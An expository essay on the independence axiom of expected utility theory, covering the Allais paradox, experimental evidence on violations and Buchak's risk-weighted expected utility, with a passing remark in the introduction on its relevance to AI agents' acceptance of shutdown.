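# Preferences that violate the independence axiom: risk, fairness and the design of AI agents

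## What does it mean for preferences to add up across possible worlds?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and values a risky option at the probability-weighted average of those numbers. This averaging depends on an assumption called the independence axiom. Roughly, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that might yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B. Many people make choices that break this rule, and some philosophers think those choices are rational. The dispute also matters for artificial agents, because several results about whether an AI system would accept shutdown or defer to a human depend on the assumption that the system maximises expected utility.

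Take a commuter with a meeting at nine. The train gets her there on time with probability 0.9 and late with probability 0.1. If she drives, she has a 0.5 chance of arriving early enough for a coffee, a 0.2 chance of arriving on time and a 0.3 chance of arriving late. Suppose her utilities are 1 for early, 0.8 for on time and 0 for late. Then:

- Train: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72
- Car: 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.66

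So she should take the train. The sum has one term for each way the morning could go, and no term depends on any other. Being late counts the same whether the alternative was having a leisurely coffee or just arriving on time. Her preferences add up across possible worlds in this sense, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.

An outcome is a complete description of what happens, as far as the agent cares about it. The example treats "on time" as a single outcome, which is fine only if the commuter cares about nothing except when she arrives. If she hates driving in the rain, "on time after a wet drive" is a different outcome and needs its own number. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a train ride is a lottery. A certain outcome is a lottery with one entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats a preference as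 a judgement that one option is more desirable or choice-worthy than another, though some economists identify preferences with the choices a person actually makes.

The utility of 0.8 comes from the commuter's preferences between lotteries. We set the best outcome (early) at 1 and the worst (late) at 0. Then we find the chance of arriving early rather than late that the commuter would consider exactly as good as arriving on time for certain. If that chance is 80 percent, the utility of arriving on time is 0.8. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made it famous in 1944. The ends of the scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If late were 10 and early were 20, on time would be 18 and every choice would stay the same. For the same reason, the method gives no way to compare one person's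 utilities with another's.

### The four axioms

Why should anyone rank lotteries by this average in the first place? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer was a theorem that starts from conditions on preferences alone. In the usual modern presentation there are four:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
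- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some chance of A, otherwise C, is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, then she prefers a chance of A, otherwise C, to the same chance of B, otherwise C, whatever C is.

In symbols, with ≻ for "is preferred to" and p for any probability above 0 and up to 1, independence is the condition that

if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C.

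Here A, B and C can be outcomes or further lotteries. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson adds a condition that textbooks often leave unstated, the reduction of compound lotteries. Under this condition, only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many coin flips or draws produce them.

The theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique once we choose its zero and unit.

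Independence is the axiom that lets preferences be represented as a sum across possible worlds, but other axioms have critics too. The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted completeness, because rationality doesn't seem to require a definite preference between every pair of hypothetical lotteries. Continuity can also seem implausible, because it implies that a person who wants ten dollars should accept some tiny chance of death to get it, though people do take such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

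Von Neumann and Morgenstern never wrote down the independence axiom. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces the omission to a technical choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined the mixing of lotteries on whole classes of equally good lotteries. That makes sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of the mixture, which amounts to assuming independence. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit statements of the axiom in 1950, in the same issue of a journal.

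The economist Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic of expected utility, as Moscati recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016). According to Fishburn and Wakker, the argument he found most convincing relied on the outcomes of a lottery being "mutually exclusive". A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right shoe, because they can wear both. But if A and C are on different branches of a lottery, nobody receives both, so C cannot make A more or less useful.

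Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives a version with a coin. Suppose you get C if the coin lands tails, and you must say in advance whether you want A or B if it lands heads. Your answer matters only if the coin lands heads, and then you face a plain choice between A and B, so you should answer as you would have without the coin.

The argument is good, but it has a gap. A and C cannot interact as shoes do, because they are mutually exclusive. But it doesn't follow that a person choosing what to get if the coin lands heads must disregard what they would have got on tails, and people who break the axiom take that into account.

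### Why independence gives straight lines

Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies independence, and the proof is short. A lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C has expected utility p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C), where u is utility. If B replaces A, the expected utility is p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(C). The term for C is the same in both, so the choice between the lotteries depends only on how A compares with B.

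The other direction takes more steps, and the commuter can serve again.

1. By continuity, arriving on time is as good to her as some lottery between early and late. She put the chance of early at 0.8.
2. By independence, she can replace "on time" with that lottery wherever it occurs, and the result is exactly as good as what she started with. (This is the version of the axiom for indifference: swapping equals for equals inside a mixture changes nothing.)
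3. After the replacement, the train offers only two outcomes. Its chance of early is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and its chance of late is 0.28. The car's chance of early is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.66.
4. Of two lotteries between early and late, she must prefer the one with the higher chance of early. The train and the car now share a 0.66 chance of early and a 0.28 chance of late. They differ only in the remaining 0.06, where the train gives early and the car gives late, and independence lets her ignore what they share.

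The numbers 0.72 and 0.66 are the expected utilities from the beginning. So a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that the agent would accept as a fair swap for the lottery. Economists call such preferences linear in the probabilities because the calculation multiplies each probability by a fixed number and nothing else.

A diagram shows this restriction. With three outcomes, two probabilities determine a lottery, because the three must sum to one. The horizontal axis shows the chance of being late, and the vertical axis shows the chance of being early. The possible lotteries fill a right-angled triangle. The corner at the origin represents a certainty of arriving on time, the right-hand corner a certainty of arriving late, and the top corner a certainty of arriving early. Lotteries get better towards the upper left.

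The train is the point at 10 percent late and 0 percent early. The commuter is indifferent between it and a lottery with 20 percent late, 40 percent on time and 40 percent early, which also has expected utility 0.72. A coin flip between these two lotteries lies halfway along the segment that joins them, and by independence it is just as good as either. Coins with other biases give the other points between them, which are equally good for the same reason. The commuter is therefore indifferent among all the lotteries on this straight segment.

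The indifference lines are also parallel. If we mix two equally good lotteries half and half with a third lottery C, each point moves halfway towards C. The segment between them shrinks to half its length but keeps its direction, and independence implies that its ends are still equally good. Since C can lie anywhere in the triangle, lines with this slope cover all of it. As Machina notes, the slope of one indifference line is therefore enough to determine an agent's preferences over the entire triangle. For the commuter the slope is 4, so she accepts a rise of one percentage point in her chance of arriving late only if her chance of arriving early rises by four points.

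This means that shifting one percentage point of probability from late to on time always adds 0.008 to her expected utility, whether the chance of lateness falls from 50 percent to 49 or from 1 percent to zero. She gives no extra weight to certainty, though many people do in the choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

### Events without given probabilities

Train timetables come with statistics. Elections and horse races mostly don't, and there the statistician Leonard Savage replaced independence with the sure-thing principle. Its informal version concerns a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win. He should then buy it without knowing which. The formal version covers pairs of options that agree in some states of the world. Fishburn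 and Wakker illustrate it with bets on a race between three horses, with payments in dollars:

| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet f | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Bet g | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Bet f′ | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Bet g′ | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Bets f and g pay the same if horse 1 wins, so the payment in that case should not affect the choice between them. Raising that payment from 3 to 4 in both bets turns f and g into f′ and g′. Someone who prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′.

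If at least three events matter to the agent, and the usual ordering and continuity conditions hold, her preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle if and only if each event can be given its own value function so that she ranks bets by the total. Expected utility also requires each function to be the event's probability multiplied by a utility function that is the same for every event. Savage needed further axioms to establish this, and from them he could derive both the agent's probabilities and her utilities. Fishburn and Wakker show that the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent when the probabilities are given and the agent cares only about how likely a bet makes each outcome.

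### Two meanings of "utility"

In ordinary speech and much moral philosophy, the utility of an outcome is how good it is for somebody, but in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it is a number that represents choices between lotteries. The two can differ. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that every extra £50 is worth as much to them as the last. One gladly accepts an even chance of winning or losing £100, but the other detests gambling and refuses. If their preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem implies that the refuser has a utility function on which each extra pound adds less than the last. This contradicts her own account of how good money is for her, unless the function measures something else.

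Some economists say the utility function was never meant to represent anything in a person's head, only to describe behaviour compactly. Critics answer that a description of choices can't explain them or justify a recommendation. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, lists whether utility functions correspond to anything mental among the questions on which there is no consensus.

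The theorem shows that an agent who satisfies the axioms maximises the average of some function. It gives no reason to think that this function measures goodness, so the claim that goodness is the thing to average needs a separate argument. It is therefore a mistake to defend maximising expected utility as common sense on the grounds that it means averaging how good the outcomes are. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that defends violations of the axiom, rightly rejects this defence before turning to any other argument.

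### Risk aversion without breaking the axiom

It is easy to assume that anyone who dislikes risk must violate independence. Most risk aversion is compatible with it.

In the 17th century Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat valued a gamble at its average payment in money. Nicholas Bernoulli challenged this rule with an example in 1728. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, doubling with each further toss. The average payment is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a modest sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed that people average the utility of money instead, and that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Machina reports that if utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person with $50,000 values the game at about $9.

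In a simpler case, the same person is offered an even chance of gaining or losing $25,000. On average she would break even. But falling from $50,000 to $25,000 would halve her wealth and lower her logarithmic utility by 0.69, while rising to $75,000 would raise it by only 0.41. She therefore refuses the gamble, and if she were stuck with it, she would pay up to about $6,700 to get out.

Her expected utility is still a sum of utilities multiplied by probabilities, so independence holds. In the triangle for these three levels of wealth, her indifference lines are still straight and parallel, with a slope of about 1.7. The slope would be 1 if she cared only about the average payment.

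But curvature can't account for every kind of caution. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected utility maximiser turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. A utility function that makes such a small bet unattractive at every level of wealth has to bend so sharply that large gains add very little utility. Rabin suggested that people instead weigh losses more heavily than gains, measured from their current position. His result counts against curved utility as an explanation of how people treat small bets, but it doesn't settle whether a rational agent should satisfy independence.

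Whatever the shape of its utility curve, an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, and an average is never larger than the largest number that goes into it. The commuter may be indifferent between two routes and toss a coin to choose, but she can't think the toss better than both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised this, and wrote that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be formulated within their system without contradiction.

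Preferences can break independence in many ways. Three kinds matter most for what follows:

- An agent may give special weight to certainty, or to the worst that could happen, so that the last percentage point of risk counts for more than the others.
- She may care that people have fair chances, and prefer tossing a coin for a prize to handing it to either of two claimants.
- She may act for several parties and multiply their expected utilities together, where expected utility theory would have her add.

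## What is the Allais paradox, and how often do people show it?

Maurice Allais's best-known example is a pair of choices that many people answer in a way no expected utility maximiser could. The first is between:

- A: 1 million for certain
- B: an 89 percent chance of 1 million, a 10 percent chance of 5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing

The second is between:

- C: an 11 percent chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing
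- D: a 10 percent chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing

(Allais used sums of 100 million and 500 million francs. Later versions are usually in dollars.)

Many people choose A and D. A makes them rich for certain, while B carries a small risk of winning nothing. In the second choice they will probably win nothing either way, so a prize five times as large seems worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

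No utility function fits both answers. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(1m) > 0.89 u(1m) + 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0).

Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10 u(5m) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m).

The two results contradict each other. The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of u, so the contradiction holds no matter how quickly extra money loses its value.

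To see where independence comes in, let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Then the four options look like this:

| | With probability 0.11 | With probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | L | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | nothing |
| D | L | nothing |

The right-hand column is the same for A and B, and the same for C and D, so by independence it should not affect either choice. That leaves the same choice both times, between 1 million and L. Economists call this the common-consequence problem.

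The table relies on an assumption called the reduction of compound lotteries, which treats an 11 percent chance of L as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of 5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox* that people who choose A and D might be rejecting this assumption and not independence. Most decision theorists have blamed independence, partly because that makes it easier to build alternative theories.

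Allais also had a second kind of example, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave its best-known numbers in 1979. People first choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Then they choose between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Economists call this the common-ratio problem because the second pair cuts each chance of winning in the first to a quarter. If we set u(0) at zero, someone who takes the sure 3,000 has u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Multiplying by 0.25 gives 0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000), so she should also take the 25 percent chance of 3,000. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 80 percent of people took the sure 3,000, but 65 percent took the 20 percent chance of 4,000.

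Both problems consist of a certainty question, in which one option is a sure amount, and a long-shot question, in which both options will probably pay nothing. People show the Allais pattern if they choose the sure amount in the certainty question and the riskier option in the long-shot question. The reverse pattern, with the riskier option in the certainty question and the safer one in the long-shot question, violates independence just as much.

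### What Allais was arguing

Mongin shows that Allais meant the paradox as an argument about what is reasonable, though textbooks mostly present it as a discovery about behaviour. It grew out of a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, where Savage and Samuelson, who had by then converted to expected utility, defended the theory against Allais and two other French engineers turned economists. They argued over whether a rational person should obey it. Hardly anyone there thought that it described real people, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for that purpose. Allais probably first tried the choices on Savage in a side conversation at the conference, and Savage gave answers that violated his own theory.

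Allais published the argument the next year. He argued that appealing to the axioms can't settle whether a rational person maximises expected utility, because we can also ask whether a rational person must follow the axioms. By his definition, a rational person ranks options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and respects stochastic dominance, but need not satisfy independence. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some.

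His opponents could have replied that this definition, like theirs, assumed what it was meant to prove. So Allais added an "experimental definition of rationality", which was to observe the choices of people whom everyone agrees are rational. He claimed that very prudent people who understand probability choose A and D.

He gave two reasons why they might. First, a prudent person can value certainty for itself. Second, the chances within a lottery can complement one another, so the value of an 11 percent chance of a million can depend on whether the other 89 percent brings a million or nothing. The second reason contradicts Samuelson's argument from mutually exclusive outcomes.

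Mongin thinks these reasons show only that a rational person *may* choose A and D. Allais was tempted by the stronger claim that some rational people *must* choose them. Mongin argues that this stronger claim could hold only for a person who chooses by a general rule that she endorses on reflection and that excludes every other answer.

In 1952 Allais sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to his seminar in Paris. He reported in 1979 that 46 percent of the 101 people whose answers he analysed violated expected utility on the paradox. These answers are weak evidence of how rational people choose, because Allais had picked many of the respondents for their reputation as theorists, which is not a good test of rationality.

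In five later controlled studies (1968 to 1979), the share of people who violated the theory on versions of the common-consequence problem ranged from 27 to 61 percent. The highest figure came from Kahneman and Tversky, who had carefully tuned the prizes and probabilities. Mongin dates the modern reading of the paradox to their paper. The earlier experimenters had asked people for their reasons, but Kahneman and Tversky recorded only choices, and most economists have since treated the paradox only as evidence about behaviour.

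### Counting the violations

*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) collects 143 versions of the common-ratio problem from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of answers. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that in 78 percent of these versions, more people chose the safer option in the certainty question than in the long-shot question, which is the direction of the Allais paradox.

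That figure includes differences too small to mean much. Blavatskyy and colleagues used a statistical test to compare how many people show the Allais pattern with how many show the reverse. The Allais pattern was more common in 59 percent of the versions and the reverse in 10 percent, with no clear difference in the rest. The evidence is weaker for the common-consequence problem. Their earlier survey of 81 versions found the Allais pattern more common in 47 percent and the reverse in 20 percent.

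The way options are presented also affects how many people show the Allais pattern. In 1992, Carlin ran an experiment with the prizes of 3,000 and 4,000. The pattern appeared in 38 of 95 people who saw plain probabilities, but in only 21 of 97 who saw the options as lotteries in stages. Stages make it easier to see what two options have in common, so some people who break the axiom may not have noticed the common part.

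### How random error can produce the pattern

Mistakes alone can also produce a surplus of Allais patterns. Suppose everyone in an experiment maximises expected utility and truly prefers the safer option in both questions. In the certainty question, the safer option is better by 0.1 on the utility scale. In the long-shot question, every chance of winning is a quarter as large, so the safer option is better by only 0.025. Suppose also that each comparison includes a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

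In the certainty question, 84 percent of people still choose the safer option. In the long-shot question only 60 percent do, because the difference between the options is smaller and the same error outweighs it more often. If a person's two errors are independent, 34 percent of people will show the Allais pattern and 10 percent the reverse, even though they all have the same underlying preferences, which satisfy the independence axiom.

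Experimenters usually choose prizes for which most people take the sure amount, so error tends to produce more Allais patterns than reverse ones. If everyone truly preferred the riskier options, error would produce more reverse patterns.

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking participants to state amounts of money. With the familiar numbers, a participant would state what sum for certain is as good as an 80 percent chance of 4,000. She would also state what sum, received with a 25 percent chance, is as good as a 20 percent chance of 4,000. An expected utility maximiser gives the same sum both times, while someone with Allais's preferences gives a larger sum the second time. Errors won't create an average difference between the two sums if they average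 out to zero. The researchers found no systematic preference of Allais's kind among 900 online participants.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute both the problem and the proposed fix. In the example above, the error applies to each comparison of lotteries as a whole and stays the same size when the probabilities shrink. If people instead waver about how much they like the prizes, the error shrinks along with the probabilities, and the same share of people should choose the safer option in both questions. On this view, the kind of error that produces the bias already departs from expected utility.

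They object to the valuations because equal errors in utility don't become equal errors in money. If utility is curved, an upward error can add more to the stated sum than a downward one subtracts. They prove that, with enough curvature and suitable errors, expected utility is compatible with any pair of positive average valuations. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, likewise argue that the difficulty of comparing a gamble with a price systematically distorts valuations.

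Echenique and Tserenjigmid return to choices but use a stricter test, which requires the majority to switch sides. In the example, majorities of 84 and 60 percent chose the safer option, so the result doesn't count against expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky's result does, because the share choosing the safer option fell from 80 percent to 35. By this test, 41 percent of the 143 versions show the Allais pattern and 7 percent show the reverse. In the choices that the 2024 team collected, both figures are 10 percent.

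The stricter test also relies on an assumption about errors. Suppose two thirds of a group truly prefer the safer option in both questions, and the rest truly prefer the riskier one. If the first group never errs in the certainty question but picks at random in the long-shot question, and the others never err, the share choosing the safer option falls from two thirds to one third. The majority has switched, though everyone's preferences satisfy independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that if we allow for such errors, choice shares can almost never count against expected utility. They simulated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's rival theory. The permissive standard detected a violation in 3 of them, and the stricter test in 9,727. That is a good reason to dislike the permissive standard, but it doesn't show that real groups are free of such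 errors.

Asking the same person the same question many times helps to separate preference from error. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of lotteries, each 11 times, and timed their answers. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better for them. Suppose that, within any time limit, however short, a student picks the first lottery at least as often as the second. Then she prefers the first, under a very wide range of assumptions about error. The researchers could identify the preference this way in almost 90 percent of cases, and both of Allais's effects were common among those cases. They agree that the earlier data couldn't rule out error, but their own results are the best evidence that some people really do have the preferences Allais described, at least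 for numbers close to the classic ones.

### What happens with other numbers

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that reuse the same few probabilities. About a third of the 143 common-ratio experiments use Kahneman and Tversky's, and 34 of the 81 common-consequence experiments use Allais's. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compares these experiments with the rest. In common-consequence experiments with Allais's probabilities, the Allais pattern is more common than its reverse by 17 percentage points. With other probabilities, the reverse is more common by 3 points. The common-ratio effect holds up better. It is more common than its reverse by 30 points with Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and by 19 points with others.

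The same team then ran both problems with 2,102 people and 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both of Allais's effects near the classic numbers, but a modest common-ratio effect and a strong *reverse* common-consequence effect over much of the rest. People also liked mixing a gamble with a sure amount, whereas an expected utility maximiser would be neutral about doing so. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility predicts this combination of results. Individuals also differed a lot, and the most common combination of preferences accounted for only 15 percent of observations.

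Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, compared $20 for certain with 45 lotteries over $10, $20 and $30, which they deliberately spread evenly. They then mixed both options with a third lottery to see whether people switched. People who had preferred the sure $20 violated independence 15 percent of the time, compared with almost 40 percent for those who had preferred the risk. Someone who first takes the sure amount can violate independence only by switching to the risk, which is the Allais pattern, and someone who first takes the risk can show only the reverse. So experiments in which most people take the sure amount give the reverse pattern little chance to appear.

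Researchers have a legitimate reason to design experiments that way. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities on a hypothetical person who follows prospect theory, and only 383 produced the Allais pattern. In most of the others, one option was too good for the person to switch. A test with arbitrary numbers can therefore miss preferences that violate independence. But this can't explain why the reverse pattern is so common in Jain and Nielsen's data. A special liking for certainty fits many choices near Allais's examples, but it doesn't describe well how people violate independence in general.

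In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) compared violations of independence with people's other inconsistencies. They had 168 students at two Californian universities make 50 investment decisions each. In each decision, the student divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three equally likely states. Some students bought less of a cheaper asset than of a more expensive one. This violates stochastic dominance, because swapping the two amounts would give the same chance of each payout for less money.

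The researchers calculated how much each student's budgets would have to shrink for the choices to fit a given theory. On average, the budgets had to shrink by 12.5 percent to fit a consistent ranking that respects stochastic dominance, and by only another 2.3 percentage points to fit expected utility. For 85 percent of the students, the first reduction was larger than the additional one. Most theories that give up independence keep the consistent ranking and stochastic dominance, so they could explain little more of this behaviour than expected utility does. But every state had a probability of one third throughout, so the experiment didn't test the small shifts in probability that Allais's examples depend on, and it can't show how common the Allais pattern is.

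### From choices to reasons

How often people violate independence is weak evidence of whether it is rational to do so. The Californian students violated stochastic dominance very often, and hardly anyone would defend that as a considered view about risk. If only one person in ten chose A and D, that would not count against Allais, provided those people had good reasons. The choices people make after thinking it over are more relevant, and the experimenters before Kahneman and Tversky tried to find out what those were.

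In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon had business people make Allais-type choices, read a written defence of each side, and then discuss their answers in an interview. Their choices moved towards independence, but the interviewer may have influenced them, so in 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. After reading both arguments, 17 of 29 people chose A and D. This result counts against Savage's claim at the Paris conference that his axioms were principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". It doesn't show that the 17 were right, because that depends on how good their reasons were.

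Slovic and Tversky then had other people rate the two arguments before choosing. These people tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly chose as expected utility requires. The experimenters couldn't reconcile the two results, and Tversky soon gave up this line of research. Mongin wants to revive it with experiments that identify the people whose choices match the rules they endorse.

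That would need a reliable way to tell a mistake from a considered preference. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on risky choices: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same behaviour appears in a related task where it is plainly a mistake. The methods identified different choices as mistakes and led to conflicting conclusions about which attitudes to risk are legitimate.

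## What can replace the sum of probability-weighted utilities?

Anyone who wants to defend choosing A and D in Allais's problem needs another way to value lotteries. Replacing each probability p in the sum with a weight such as p² would make uncertain prizes count for less, but it fails because it can lead someone to reject an option that can't turn out worse than the alternative. Suppose she can have 1 million for certain, with utility 1, or a coin toss between 1 million and 1 million plus a dollar. Each outcome of the coin toss gets a weight of only 0.25, so the toss is worth about 0.5, and she turns it down.

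In 1982 the economist John Quiggin avoided this problem by applying the weights to the probability of getting *at least* as good an outcome. Such theories are called rank-dependent, because an outcome's weight depends on where it ranks among the others. Quiggin wanted to describe behaviour, and Kahneman and Tversky adopted the same idea in their 1992 version of prospect theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended it as a theory of rational choice in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), under the name risk-weighted expected utility. Easwaran notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026) that her formula is the same as Quiggin's and only the interpretation is new.

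### Start from the worst and add the improvements

An unfamiliar way to calculate an ordinary expected utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is sure to get at least that much. It then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next, multiplied by the probability of doing at least as well as the higher outcome.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of a man choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up may fail (probability 0.2, utility 1), do moderately well (0.5, utility 4), do very well (0.29, utility 6) or do amazingly well (0.01, utility 7). He gets at least 1 in any case, has a 0.8 chance of at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 0.01 chance of a further 1:

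1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

The usual sum gives the same number, so an expected utility maximiser would just prefer the start-up.

Buchak's theory replaces each probability in this calculation with r(p), where r is the agent's risk function. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, the value of the lottery is

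u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, and the man takes the stable job. If r(p) is the square root of p, the start-up is worth 4.88 and he takes the risk.

If p is the probability that a lottery yields at least a given utility, then p² is the probability that two independent draws from it both yield at least that much. An agent with the risk function p² therefore values a lottery at the expected utility of the worse of two draws.

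### The Allais choices

Let nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². Then:

- A (1 million for certain): 1
- B (89 percent chance of 1 million, 10 percent of 5 million): 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C (11 percent chance of 1 million): 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D (10 percent chance of 5 million): 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent chooses A and D, as Allais thought a prudent person might.

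The result holds for a range of utilities. Let v be the utility of 5 million. A beats B if 1 > 0.9801 + 0.01(v − 1), which means v < 2.99. D beats C if 0.01v > 0.0121, which means v > 1.21. Any v between 1.21 and 2.99 therefore gives the Allais pattern. For an expected utility maximiser, the same preferences require v < 1.1 and v > 1.1, which is impossible.

Other risk functions also give the pattern for some value of v, provided that r rises more between 0.99 and 1 than between 0.10 and 0.11. With p², the rises are 0.0199 and 0.0021, so an increase in probability from 0.99 to 1 counts more than nine times as much as an increase from 0.10 to 0.11.

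But p² can't produce Allais's other pattern, the common-ratio effect. If the utility of 4,000 is 1, the agent prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000 when the utility of 3,000 is above 0.8² = 0.64. She prefers a 25 percent chance of 3,000 to a 20 percent chance of 4,000 when the utility of 3,000 is above 0.2²/0.25², which is also 0.64. So she never switches from 3,000 in the first choice to 4,000 in the second, and the same is true for any other power of p. A risk function halfway between p and p² allows the switch if the utility of 3,000 is between 0.72 and 0.768.

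A risk function also deals with Rabin's problem about small bets. An agent for whom every dollar is worth the same and r(0.5) = 0.48 turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at every level of wealth. Yet she accepts an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $2,200, because her caution comes from how she weights the two outcomes, not from the diminishing value of money.

### Buchak's case for a third component

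Decision theory is supposed to tell an agent how to pursue her ends. Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that what an agent wants, how much she wants it and how likely each action is to bring it about do not settle what she should do. Two people can agree on all of that and still differ over whether it is better to be sure of something decent or to have a chance of something excellent. Expected utility theory requires the risk function r(p) = p, but Buchak thinks rational people may also choose others.

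On her view, the risk function measures how much weight the agent gives to the worse and the better possibilities when judging an action as a whole. It is neither a belief, such as an estimate of how likely a bad result is, nor a desire, such as a taste for thrills.

To make this convincing, Buchak has to show that we can tell the three components apart. The old method of measuring utility can no longer separate them. The commuter in the first section found arriving on time as good as an 80 percent chance of arriving early, so we concluded that the utility of arriving on time was 0.8. If her risk function is p², that utility is 0.64.

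Buchak measures utilities by trade-offs. Suppose someone is indifferent between the two coin bets in each of the first three rows:

| | One bet (heads / tails) | Other bet (heads / tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $10 / $150 | $0 / $170 |
| Row 2 | $110 / $150 | $100 / $170 |
| Row 3 | $10 / $50 | $0 / $70 |
| Row 4 | $110 / $50 | $100 / $70 |

In rows 1 and 2, an extra $10 on heads makes up for $20 less on tails, whether it raises the heads prize from $0 to $10 or from $100 to $110. An expected utility theorist infers that these two increases are worth the same. Since the first increase also makes up for the loss in row 3, the second must make up for the loss in row 4, so the agent should be indifferent there too.

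She might well prefer $100 / $70. In the first three rows, heads is the worse side, so the extra $10 improves the worst case. In row 4, tails is the worse side, and the trade takes $20 from the worst case to add $10 to the best. An agent with r(0.5) = 1/3, for whom every dollar is worth the same, has exactly these preferences. She gives the worse side of a coin a weight of 2/3, so she values $110 / $50 at $70 and $100 / $70 at $80.

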